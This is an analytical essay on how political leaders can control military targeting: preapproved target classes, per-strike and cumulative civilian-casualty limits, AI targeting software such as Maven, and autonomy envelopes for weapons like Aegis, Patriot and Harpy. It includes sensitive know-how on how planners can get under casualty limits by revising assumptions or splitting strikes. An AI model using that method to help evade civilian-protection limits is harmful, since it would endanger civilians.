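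That work needs people inside the armed forces whose job is to raise doubts. Hegseth dismissed the services' top military lawyers, saying he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief", CBS News reported. According to Savage, he also closed Pentagon offices that worked to prevent civilian harm. Civilians who reshape the military to fit their own view of war practise something close to subjective control. Huntington's theory gives Hegseth little support because he gave commanders more freedom while weakening part of the profession that was supposed to justify that freedom.

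Software also makes it harder to separate ends from means. Maven can rank targets by importance, but importance depends on what the war is for. A commander trying to stop missile fire would put launchers at the top, while a government trying to force a negotiation might put power stations there. Huntington's own division of responsibilities leaves that choice to civilians. If an officer or a contractor makes it while setting up the program, civilian leaders have lost control of a political decision, perhaps without anyone noticing. If political leaders make it, they influence the whole target list without reviewing any individual target.

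## Approving kinds of target and casualty limits in advance

Leaders who cannot read hundreds of target files a day can still decide what kinds of target their forces may bomb. A preapproved target class is a kind of target, such as radar sites or fuel depots, that leaders have cleared in advance, so individual targets within it need no further political approval. Leaders usually attach conditions, which can limit the permission to certain areas, weapons or hours, or set a casualty threshold above which a strike needs higher approval. They must also name who decides on exceptions.

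NATO's phases in Kosovo worked roughly like this, and the alliance had already used a version of the approach in Bosnia in 1995. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* (1999), NATO and the United Nations approved a category of targets before the Bosnia operation began. The air commander, General Michael Ryan, then personally approved every point to be bombed. Politicians can therefore approve a category of targets while a senior officer still checks each one.

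Advance approval can come with very narrow conditions. In Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), American officials described parts of Iraq and Syria where commanders could accept up to 10 civilian casualties in a strike. Such an area might be no bigger than a city block, and the permission might last only a few hours.

### A rule for bridges

Suppose a government wants to stop an enemy from supplying its troops. The defence minister might sign a rule like this:

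- For the next 14 days, commanders may strike road and rail bridges on the enemy's supply routes.
- Intelligence less than 72 hours old must show enemy military traffic crossing the bridge.
- Forces must strike between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., with guided weapons.
- The collateral damage estimate must be no higher than five civilian deaths.
- The theatre commander decides strikes with an estimate of six to 20 deaths. The minister decides all other exceptions.

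The first bridge to come up for approval crosses a river in farmland. Drone video from the night before shows army fuel trucks driving over it, and analysts expect one civilian death if a guided bomb hits it at 2 a.m. A colonel can approve the strike in minutes without informing the minister.

The second bridge is in a small town. No army trucks use it, but a military communications cable runs across it. American military sources told Human Rights Watch that planners in Kosovo often picked bridges for such reasons or as symbols. The strike is estimated to kill only two people, but it fails the traffic condition, so it goes to the minister, who can ask whether cutting one cable justifies destroying a town's bridge. If the rule had covered any bridge "of military value", the colonel could have approved this strike too.

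The third is the B1 bridge at Karaj. One American defence official told Axios that Iran had secretly moved missile parts across it. A second called it a "planned military supply route" but did not say that Iran was using it yet. The bridge meets the traffic condition if planners have recent pictures of missile parts on it, but not if they know only of a plan to use it. If it meets the condition and the casualty estimate for a night strike is five, the colonel could bring down what President Trump called the biggest bridge in Iran, because the minister did not think to add a condition about famous bridges or likely retaliation.

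### Judging the policy

The main argument for class approval is that it lets leaders decide questions they are equipped to answer. Ministers can make the political judgement of whether slowing an enemy's advance justifies cutting roads that civilians also need, and their answer can apply to thousands of strikes. They have little to add on whether an aim point should move thirty metres. A president can properly debate one rule in two hours, which is far too little time to review a thousand targets.

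Approving classes of target in advance also saves commanders time. David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign, recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. Once leaders have cleared a class, planners can also attack a whole system together, which would have addressed the complaint about the half-approved oil refinery in Kosovo.

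A casualty threshold can also reflect a political judgement. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* reports that the American threshold was 30 just after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but as low as one in Afghanistan during the later troop surge, because Washington feared a backlash. Military Times reports a threshold of nine for Afghanistan in 2010. The two Afghan figures may belong to different operations, since several thresholds could apply in one war. A retired officer told Military Times that the number depended partly on how local people felt about foreign troops. A president can weigh that without reviewing individual targets.

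Some people who work to protect civilians also wanted a number. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the trade publication Defense Daily that without one, or something like it, nothing forces the military to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable.

### Thirty deaths in Iraq

The United States first set casualty thresholds partly to spare commanders from arguing over individual strikes. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that on the first day of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, a drone crew found Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, getting into his car. A military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later, U.S. Central Command held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance. A general with a limit of six could then fire without further debate if there were four bystanders.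 Gersten was in the room in 2001 and thought the lawyer was wrong, so his account may be a little one-sided.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, according to *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003), a New York Times report on a briefing by the general who ran the air war. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved and went ahead.

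Common Dreams' *How many civilian deaths are acceptable* (2009) quotes a written question in which Senator John Kerry put the threshold higher, at 50, citing the Times. This looks like a confusion with the number of strikes, since the Times article and Human Rights Watch both give 30. Kerry asked whether the policy still applied in Afghanistan, and the Pentagon classified its answer.

There is a military reason for such secrecy. A former senior officer told BuzzFeed News that if a president announces that forces will not strike when civilians are present, militants will never travel without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back. But secrecy also prevents voters from judging the casualty limit.

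Rumsfeld approved every strike referred to him, so it is unclear whether his review restrained commanders. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* quotes the writer Andrew Cockburn, who calls the approvals "pretty much pro forma". Rumsfeld had time to consider the strikes, since he received only about 50 of the 20,000 that allied aircraft carried out, or a few a day at most. The threshold may still have restrained commanders if they changed or dropped strikes they expected him to refuse.

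A casualty threshold determines who may approve an attack, but an attack below the threshold can still be unlawful, as a former military lawyer explained to BuzzFeed News. Killing two civilians to destroy one empty truck may be excessive, for example, although two is below almost any threshold. People under pressure can forget this. An intelligence official recalled a soldier in a drone unit saying of his team's decisions, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot."

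Military officers can also decide the exceptions without any civilian official. In the war against Islamic State, a coalition spokesman confirmed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* that decisions on strikes that might kill civilians had moved down from the head of Central Command to the task force commander or his deputy. Gersten, who was a deputy there, sometimes needed a higher casualty limit and woke General Lloyd Austin at Central Command to ask for it. He says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Only the riskiest strikes went to the White House. In 2018 the Pentagon removed these casualty thresholds from its doctrine, saying it had found them neither effective nor useful.

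### Israel's orders of October 2023

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led fighters stormed into southern Israel, the Israeli military leadership let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reports that the order made the highest of Israel's four risk levels the standard. The levels allowed zero, five, 10 or 20 civilian deaths. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often needed to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians, and the limit had rarely reached 10.

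The order also widened the range of permitted targets. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers. Officers could now attack the lowest-ranking fighters, even at home among relatives. They could also target Hamas's lookouts, and money changers whom they suspected of moving money for the group. Strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or, sometimes, political leaders.

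Airwars counted 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in Gaza that October, almost five times its count for any comparable period elsewhere. The higher threshold of 20 probably contributed a good deal, but nobody can say how much, because Israel was also hitting more targets, often with one-ton bombs. The Israeli military told the Times that its methods had consistently followed the law, and that the scale of Hamas's attack and the group's use of tunnels and civilian areas made the war hardly comparable with others.

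A written casualty limit is at least easy to change. On 5 November the military leadership cut the limit from 20 to 10 for strikes on junior fighters who posed no immediate danger to Israeli troops. Officers could exceed it only with special permission, and by late January they needed permission for nearly all such strikes.

Kingsley attributes these orders to the military high command and says political leaders were involved only in approving some of the largest strikes. A casualty limit gives political leaders control over targets only if they set the limit themselves or decide the exceptions.

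### "Dual use"

The wording of a target class can matter as much as the casualty limit attached to it. Lawyers call a bridge or power plant that serves both soldiers and civilians a dual-use object. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* explains that such an object will usually count as a military objective while the armed forces are using it, even if most of its users are civilians. Armies use ordinary roads and power grids, so a class called "dual-use infrastructure" could include much of a country's infrastructure. Each attack would still have to pass the legal test of proportionality, but the leaders' own limit on kinds of target would rule out very little.

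In the spring of 2026 Trump's aides argued for classes about as wide as this. i24NEWS's *Trump*, relaying a Washington Post report, says that Hegseth and others briefed the president on the legal case for striking Iran's bridges and power plants. They said that roads could carry military equipment, and that hitting power plants could stir up unrest and so complicate Iran's nuclear plans. The argument about unrest depends on how civilians would react, and has little to do with whether the army uses the electricity. Geoffrey Corn, a former Army lawyer, replied that whether such things are lawful targets depends on the circumstances "for each object". *Two distinct reasons striking Iran's power plants is lawful* (2026) defends attacks on the plants and suggests that such attacks may be the best path to peace. A president could accept that legal view and still want to decide which plants to spare.

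A leader who approves "military logistics" as a kind of target may be picturing fuel depots, not bridges. By July the American military was describing some of its targets in Iran as military logistics infrastructure. Iran said that they included six bridges, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. strikes bridges in Iran, Tehran targets U.S. bases in the Gulf* (2026). Within a week, DW's *US strikes on southern Iran infrastructure widen war* (2026) reported eight destroyed bridges in one province and relayed Iranian reports of strikes on railways and desalination plants.

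Broad categories of target have more effect when junior officers can approve strikes on them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former security officials who said the Trump administration had broadened its target categories and lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force.

Leaders can tighten a definition by asking for evidence that somebody can check, such as military traffic within the past 72 hours. For fixed targets, they can also ask for a list. A supply route may have only forty bridges, and a minister could read the list once, remove three and insist on seeing any later additions. This does not work for launchers or vehicles, which nobody can list beforehand.

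### Getting under the limit

If a planner estimates that a strike will cause seven deaths and the limit is five, the planner can lower the estimate by making the strike less deadly. Military Times gives the example of a bank that holds Islamic State's cash. Forces can hit it at night, with the least lethal bomb, at an angle that spares the buildings next door. When planners make such changes to stay within the limit, they save lives without having to refer the strike for higher approval.

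The estimate also rests on assumptions that planners can change without making anyone safer. They have to guess how many people live in a building, how many have fled and how many of those left are fighters. Someone who needs an estimate of five may revise these guesses until they produce it, and may do so in good faith. A planner could also divide an attack expected to kill eight people into two that are each expected to kill four.

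People outside the military can't easily tell how common this is, partly because the military so seldom compares its estimates with actual casualties. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 war, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon never checks anticipated deaths against actual ones, and that his own figures had come from old censuses. A Pentagon spokesman replied that so many things affect civilian casualties that it is generally impractical to isolate how well one estimating tool reduces them. But the Pentagon could compare its forecasts with the results without isolating the tool's effect. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, said that forecasts and results did differ and that the military needed the comparison to correct its tools.

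The method Israeli officers often used in Gaza shows how wrong an estimate can be. They divided the territory into 620 sectors and compared phone activity in each with its prewar level. If most of a neighbourhood's phones had gone, they assumed most of the people in any building there had gone too. On 16 November 2023 Israel struck a house on the edge of Gaza City, saying it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. The neighbourhood had largely emptied, so according to Kingsley the formula would have suggested a handful of people inside. A strike with that estimate could pass under a limit of five. But relatives had moved in, and 52 people were there. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead.

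### A total that nobody approved

Even with accurate estimates, a threshold for each strike doesn't limit total deaths. If the limit were five expected deaths, 300 strikes could together be expected to kill up to 1,500 people without any of them being referred for political approval. The expected total was about the same in 2003 for the strikes that Rumsfeld had to approve individually, more than 50 of them, each likely to kill more than 30 people. At the average pace of the 2026 campaign against Iran, American forces would carry out 300 strikes in less than a day.

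Few strikes would have an estimate of exactly five, so 1,500 is the maximum. But even an average of half a death per strike comes to 150, five times the number at which a single strike once had to go to the defence secretary. The minister who signed the bridge rule might or might not have accepted 150 deaths for the sake of the supply routes, but the rule did not require anyone to ask about the total.

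Leaders can also set a cumulative limit on the number of civilians endangered over a period or in an area. Staff add the estimate for each approved strike to a running count, and once the count reaches the limit, further strikes need approval from higher up. On 8 October 2023, Israel's high command ordered that strikes in Gaza could endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, a limit it removed after two days. Twenty-five strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each would have reached it. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* quotes the researcher Brianna Rosen saying that Israel attacked roughly 25,000 targets in the first two months, or about 400 a day. At that rate, a daily total of 500 allows an average of little more than one civilian per strike, so the daily limit could have been much stricter than the limit on each strike.

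Officials described the limit of 500 as a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill. Leaders could reduce that risk by setting the limit well below what they expect forces to need, so that reaching it prompts questions.

A daily total can also run out before a more urgent target appears. If morning strikes on warehouses use it up, an officer who spots a missile launcher at dusk has to ask permission to strike it. A weekly total with part held back for urgent strikes would help, though commanders might still rush to use what was left on the last day.

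Counting deaths is a bigger obstacle. A running total of estimates repeats any error in them. The Malaka house would have added a handful to the day's count instead of 42. A total of confirmed deaths would be more reliable but would come very late. In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025 (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). That figure covers only incidents in which the Pentagon thought it more likely than not that civilians had died. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds dozens of victims missing from the military's accounts.

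Staff could base the daily total on estimates and correct it as reports of deaths came in. Leaders could also order forces to stop when reported deaths differ greatly from the estimates. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that the United States has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would apply after a disaster even if the estimate had been zero.

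### When software sorts the targets

Under the bridge rule, somebody has to decide whether a bridge carries military traffic and estimate how many people are likely to be near it. Software can now help with both. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* says Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes on Iran, though "supported" could mean anything from finding a target to displaying its file.

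Before a program can sort bridges, someone has to turn the minister's words into settings. "Enemy military traffic" becomes a type of vehicle, a minimum number of them and a minimum score for accepting an identification. If an engineer lowers that score from 90 to 70, more bridges enter the class, even though the wording of the minister's rule hasn't changed. Rosen raises the same worry about software that identifies people, such as Israel's Lavender system. If such software treats moving house often as a sign that someone is a militant, it will pick out many civilians in a refugee population.

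The estimate depends on settings too. Palantir sells a tool that searches for schools, hospitals and homes around a proposed target. One of its engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that users choose the radius, the sources of data and the number of checks. The search always includes the no-strike list, which can be out of date. A clear result therefore means only that the chosen sources show no such buildings within the chosen radius. The tool could still improve on current practice, because it can draw on phone locations, aid workers' reports and recent video that staff could never review in time.

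When one program both classifies a building and estimates civilian casualties, a single mistake can affect both results. If it mistakes a block of flats for a barracks, it may also count the residents as soldiers, so the building enters the approved class and the casualty estimate drops to zero. The planners who bombed the Al Firdos bunker in 1991 made much the same error without software, but only about one building. A program that misses one person in every building would leave 300 people out of the count over 300 strikes, and no single file would look odd. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that users may be unable to see that such an inference is unreliable when they rely on it.

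Leaders who approve a class of target would therefore also need to approve the software's main settings and see how it performs on past strikes where investigators know who died. Legislators could ask for the same results. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

Software could make a cumulative limit much easier to enforce. If every strike passes through one program, it can keep the total and hold the next strike until someone senior approves it. But the total would still need correcting against actual deaths, and the Pentagon has weakened its ability to find them. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that it has cut staff who worked on protecting civilians, scrapped a records database and developed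 an AI assistant to speed up the work. Such an assistant could miss the same people as the original estimate if it relied on the same data.

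## Setting the limits within which a weapon may pick its own targets

A colonel who follows a rule for striking bridges still orders each strike, and may notice that something in the file looks wrong. Once an autonomous weapon is activated, nobody has a chance to notice such a problem before each strike, so leaders who want a say over its targets must have their say before activation.

Political leaders can have a say over targets by setting an autonomy envelope, which specifies what types of target a weapon may attack without further approval, where, when and how many times. The envelope also needs conditions for stopping.

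### The parts of an envelope

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, wants a treaty that would make such limits compulsory. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes a limit for each part:

- The weapon may attack only things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. It may never target people.
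- It may operate only in a limited area and for a limited time.
- It may make only a limited number of attacks.
- Forces may use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person must be able to supervise it, intervene and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The first limit would exclude bridges from the targets a weapon may pick, because they are usually military objectives only while an army uses them. A weapon that identifies bridges by their shape cannot determine whether the lorries on one belong to the army.

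The ICRC calls for these limits because people who activate an autonomous weapon do not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. They must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period, and allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC argues that they can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. A minister judging whether the possible strikes are politically acceptable has the same difficulty, and needs strict limits for the same reason.

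Governments have accepted limits like these before. The ICRC points to a 1907 treaty under which some naval mines had to become harmless once the user lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions permits certain weapons that scatter smaller munitions, but only if they carry fewer than ten. Each smaller munition must be designed to find and attack a single object and have electronic means of destroying and deactivating itself.

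No treaty specifies which rank must set each of the limits within which a weapon may pick its own targets. The table shows a division of responsibility that would leave the political choices to politicians.

| Part | What a minister could decide | What officers could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Which types to allow, and which individual targets to exclude | The sensor profile that counts as a match, set by technical staff and checked by lawyers |
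| Area | The outer boundary, and the distance to keep from neutral borders | The area for each mission, set by the theatre commander |
| Duration | The longest permitted period | The start and end times, set by the mission commander |
| Number of attacks | A maximum for each mission and for each day | A lower number if the mission needs fewer |
| Stopping | What the weapon does if it loses its link, and when to halt all missions | Whether to stop a particular attack, decided by the operator |

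Officers could fill in their column in an hour if the minister had already settled the other one. The sensor profile needs the most care because, like the software settings for the bridge rule, it can permit attacks on targets the minister never meant to allow.

### What Aegis and Patriot crews fix beforehand

In air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to fire, armed forces have worked for decades with envelopes, the limits within which a weapon may pick its own targets. The U.S. Navy first sent Aegis, which connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles, to sea in 1983. Its designers wanted ships to survive a large salvo of Soviet anti-ship missiles.

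An Aegis crew prepares rules called doctrine statements before a threat appears. These determine how the computer treats a radar contact, based on features such as its speed, height, heading and distance. The captain approves the rules, and the crew selects a mode. In manual mode, people carry out most of the steps. Two intermediate modes automate more steps, but a person still has to act before the ship fires a missile. In the fourth mode, Auto-Special, the system fires at anything that fits the doctrine unless somebody stops it. The crew also has a switch that blocks the weapons from firing.

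Aegis satisfies much of what the ICRC asks for. The targets are mostly missiles and aircraft, the area is the air and sea around one ship, and the captain can end the automatic mode at any moment. The people who set the limits are aboard the ship, so they can see the system's data and may die if they get the limits wrong. A commander who sends a drone 300 kilometres away has less information and faces less danger. Presidents don't write doctrine statements, but they can decide whether the ship sails into a crowded gulf and under what rules of engagement.

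Patriot, the U.S. Army's ground-based air-defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator orders each launch, and an automatic mode. The crew chooses the mode and decides whether the launchers are on standby or ready to fire. The software uses set criteria to sort radar tracks into categories such as aircraft and ballistic missiles. Engineers wrote most of those criteria long beforehand.

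During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's electronic query got no reply identifying it as friendly. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in self-defence. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, when they could have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The battery also lacked the communications equipment its crew needed to compare what they saw with what other units saw.

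On 2 April another battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has studied the incident, an officer ordered the launchers moved from standby to ready but did not intend them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. The missiles destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The criteria that misclassified the Tornado were the target-type part of the envelope. The engineers had reason to make them broad, since a battery that ignores an unfamiliar missile may not survive. But broad criteria were a poor fit for the Iraq war, in which Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later recommended giving operators more control. That would have helped in the second case,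 but in the Tornado case a person did decide to fire, relying on the system's wrong classification.

### Six hours, one area, twelve attacks

Offensive weapons can work within an envelope too. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. A minister might allow a mission in which similar drones may attack only enemy air-defence radars, in one stretch of desert, for six hours, and at most 12 times. Each drone can attack only once, so the commander can enforce the limit on attacks by launching no more than 12.

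If 2 per cent of the drones' identifications are wrong, each attack has a 98 per cent chance of hitting an enemy radar. The chance that all 12 do is 0.98 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 78 per cent. That leaves about a 22 per cent chance that at least one drone hits something else.

| Attacks | Wrong attacks to expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10% |
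| 12 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 20 | almost 100% |

A minister can act on these figures. A 22 per cent chance of hitting a weather radar in an empty desert may be worth taking. If the minister will accept only 10 per cent, the commander can launch five drones instead of 12, or find a weapon whose error rate is below 0.9 per cent. Over 1,000 attacks, the weapon is almost certain to hit the wrong thing, and the minister has to decide whether about 20 wrong attacks are acceptable. A cap on each mission, like a casualty threshold for each strike, does not limit the total. For example, 84 missions with 12 attacks each come to slightly more than 1,000 attacks.

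The calculation treats each mistake as independent of the others, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. If one drone confuses a type of ship's radar with an enemy radar, the others may too. At the extreme, there would be a 2 per cent chance that all 12 attacks were wrong and a 98 per cent chance that none was. The chance of any wrong attack would be lower than if mistakes were independent, but only the cap would keep the number of wrong attacks to 12.

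The error rate also depends on the area. Suppose the desert contains 50 enemy radars and 500 other transmitters, and the drones recognise 49 of the 50 radars but mistake one in 500 of the other transmitters for a target. One of their 50 identifications is then wrong, which is the 2 per cent assumed above. If a commander moves the same drones to a busy port with 50 enemy radars and 5,000 other transmitters, they will make about ten mistakes among 59 identifications. The error rate rises to 17 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 12 attacks is wrong rises to almost 90 per cent. Patriot had much the same problem when there were many friendly aircraft in the sky.

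A minister should therefore ask where the 2 per cent figure came from. Testers need about 150 correct identifications in a row, in conditions like those of the mission, to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than 2 per cent. An enemy will try to make the mission's conditions different from those of the test. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

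### Strikes that the envelope permits

A weapon can make no mistakes, stay within limits that a minister has approved, and still cause a political disaster. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. The radar was a military installation, but it belonged to the network that warns Moscow of a nuclear attack, and American officials worried that Russia might see such strikes as an attempt to blind it. Ukraine appears to have chosen that target deliberately, but an autonomous drone allowed to attack "enemy radars" could strike a similar one without anyone having thought about nuclear war.

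In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower took a much larger risk of this kind, with people rather than machines, when he approved advance authority for a few senior commanders to use nuclear weapons. Detailed instructions followed in 1959. They covered attacks on the United States and major assaults on its forces abroad, and applied only when there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president. The arrangement had some parts of an envelope, including a trigger, a set of permitted responses and a list of people who could act.

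In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that under Eisenhower's instructions a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. The commander could still hold back if he realised that Eisenhower had not foreseen the situation. A drone has no such discretion, so whoever writes its limits has to anticipate the situations it may face. But a drone limited to 12 attacks cannot exceed that number, whereas a frightened general may stretch his instructions.

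Supporters of envelopes can reply that leaders should approve the worst permitted outcome as well as the likely one. Before signing, the minister would ask advisers to name the most damaging strike the envelope allows, then either accept it or rule it out. If the advisers cannot describe that strike, the envelope is too large. For the radar mission, the minister and advisers might exclude early-warning radars by name, keep the area 50 kilometres from any neutral border, and check whether foreign advisers work at any of the sites.

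Setting limits in advance works quite well against dangers that come from a target's location or purpose, because someone can look these up beforehand. It works less well when the politics change during the mission. If the government agrees to a ceasefire in the third hour, a drone that has lost its link may still attack in the sixth. The ICRC warns that changes after activation can invalidate the earlier legal judgement, and that such changes become more likely as the weapon operates over a larger area or for longer. The time limit should therefore be no longer than the minister is willing to go without being able to change course, which might be six hours on a quiet front but zero on the eve of a ceasefire.

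Reviewing targets individually would not remove all the danger either, since leaders can approve a strike without knowing the fact that makes it disastrous. But a leader who saw the Armavir radar on a target list could at least ask what it was for. Leaders lose that chance when they approve an envelope instead, so an envelope makes most sense where they could not have used the chance anyway, as in missile defence, or where the area contains nothing politically important.

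### Reviewing the weapon and approving the mission

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It also does not define the appropriate level of judgment, which can therefore differ between a ship's defences and a drone over a city.

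The directive also sets core limits on a weapon that picks its own targets. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the three levels of autonomy into which the Pentagon sorts weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, an operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it, and an autonomous weapon selects its own without needing supervision. Weapons must pass a senior review unless the Pentagon's directive exempts them. Exempt weapons include supervised systems, such as Aegis and Patriot, that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack.

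Breaking Defense reports that Pentagon policy requires two reviews, one before formal development begins and one before the armed forces field the weapon. Two under secretaries of defence, who are civilian political appointees, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon each time. The deputy secretary of defence can waive either review in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the 2023 revision added a working group to gather information for the reviewers but left the approval requirements unchanged (Breaking Defense, 2023).

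These reviews give civilians a real say over which weapons exist, but they do not decide where a commander will use a particular weapon or for how long. The reviewers might approve a radar-hunting drone after tests in a desert, and a commander might then use it beside a port. The directive expects commanders to follow the law and the rules of engagement, but it does not require a political leader to approve the limits for each mission. A president who wants that power has to reserve it in the orders for the campaign.

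The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its 2023 directive and ordered annual reviews. Some details of the 2023 rules may therefore no longer apply. A Senate committee has backed a bill that would write the human-judgment standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Annual reviews make sense for technology that changes this fast, but unless Congress legislates, they also let each administration loosen the limits without its approval.

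The Pentagon is also creating a headquarters for these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan for a command under a four-star officer that would begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. The memo describes the mission as building and sustaining large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that a drone should cost the enemy more than it costs the United States. Vincent quotes nothing from the memo about who will set the limits for a mission. If the command succeeds, commanders will have to set limits for many more missions.

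Britain's rules of November 2024 use a different phrase for a similar idea, calling for "appropriate human oversight", and an earlier policy paper describes meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In its 2025 defence review, the British government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, argues that Britain's plans for autonomous targeting raise doubts about human control, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Such records matter for setting envelopes, because a ministry that does not record whom its weapons hurt cannot work out their error rate in war and must rely on test results.

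### A supplier's limits

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, fought over whether a supplier may set limits too. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court.

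The June memorandum sets out the government's side. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that many people read the rule on contracts as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

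The government's argument is strongest for a mission already under way. If a company could switch off a model during an operation, its executives could veto the use of force. Feaver's "right to be wrong" does not extend to contractors.

This argument is weaker as a reason to punish a company for refusing to sell something. A supplier that states its limits before signing leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, and at least one competitor's model, Grok, was already in military use during the Iran war. People who want autonomous weapons restricted therefore can't rely on a supplier's limits, which last only until another company accepts the work. Anthropic's warning about reliability is separate from its refusal. If an engineer knows that a model fails in certain conditions, a minister needs that information to set the weapon's limits, whoever has the final say.

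### Geneva, November 2026

An international treaty could set outer limits that no government or supplier could change alone. Countries have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by 2026, but the convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without one. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

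The draft's wording became weaker on the last night of talks. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia, though most of the last-minute objections he describes are Russian. Both countries want more freedom to develop these weapons, according to ABC News.

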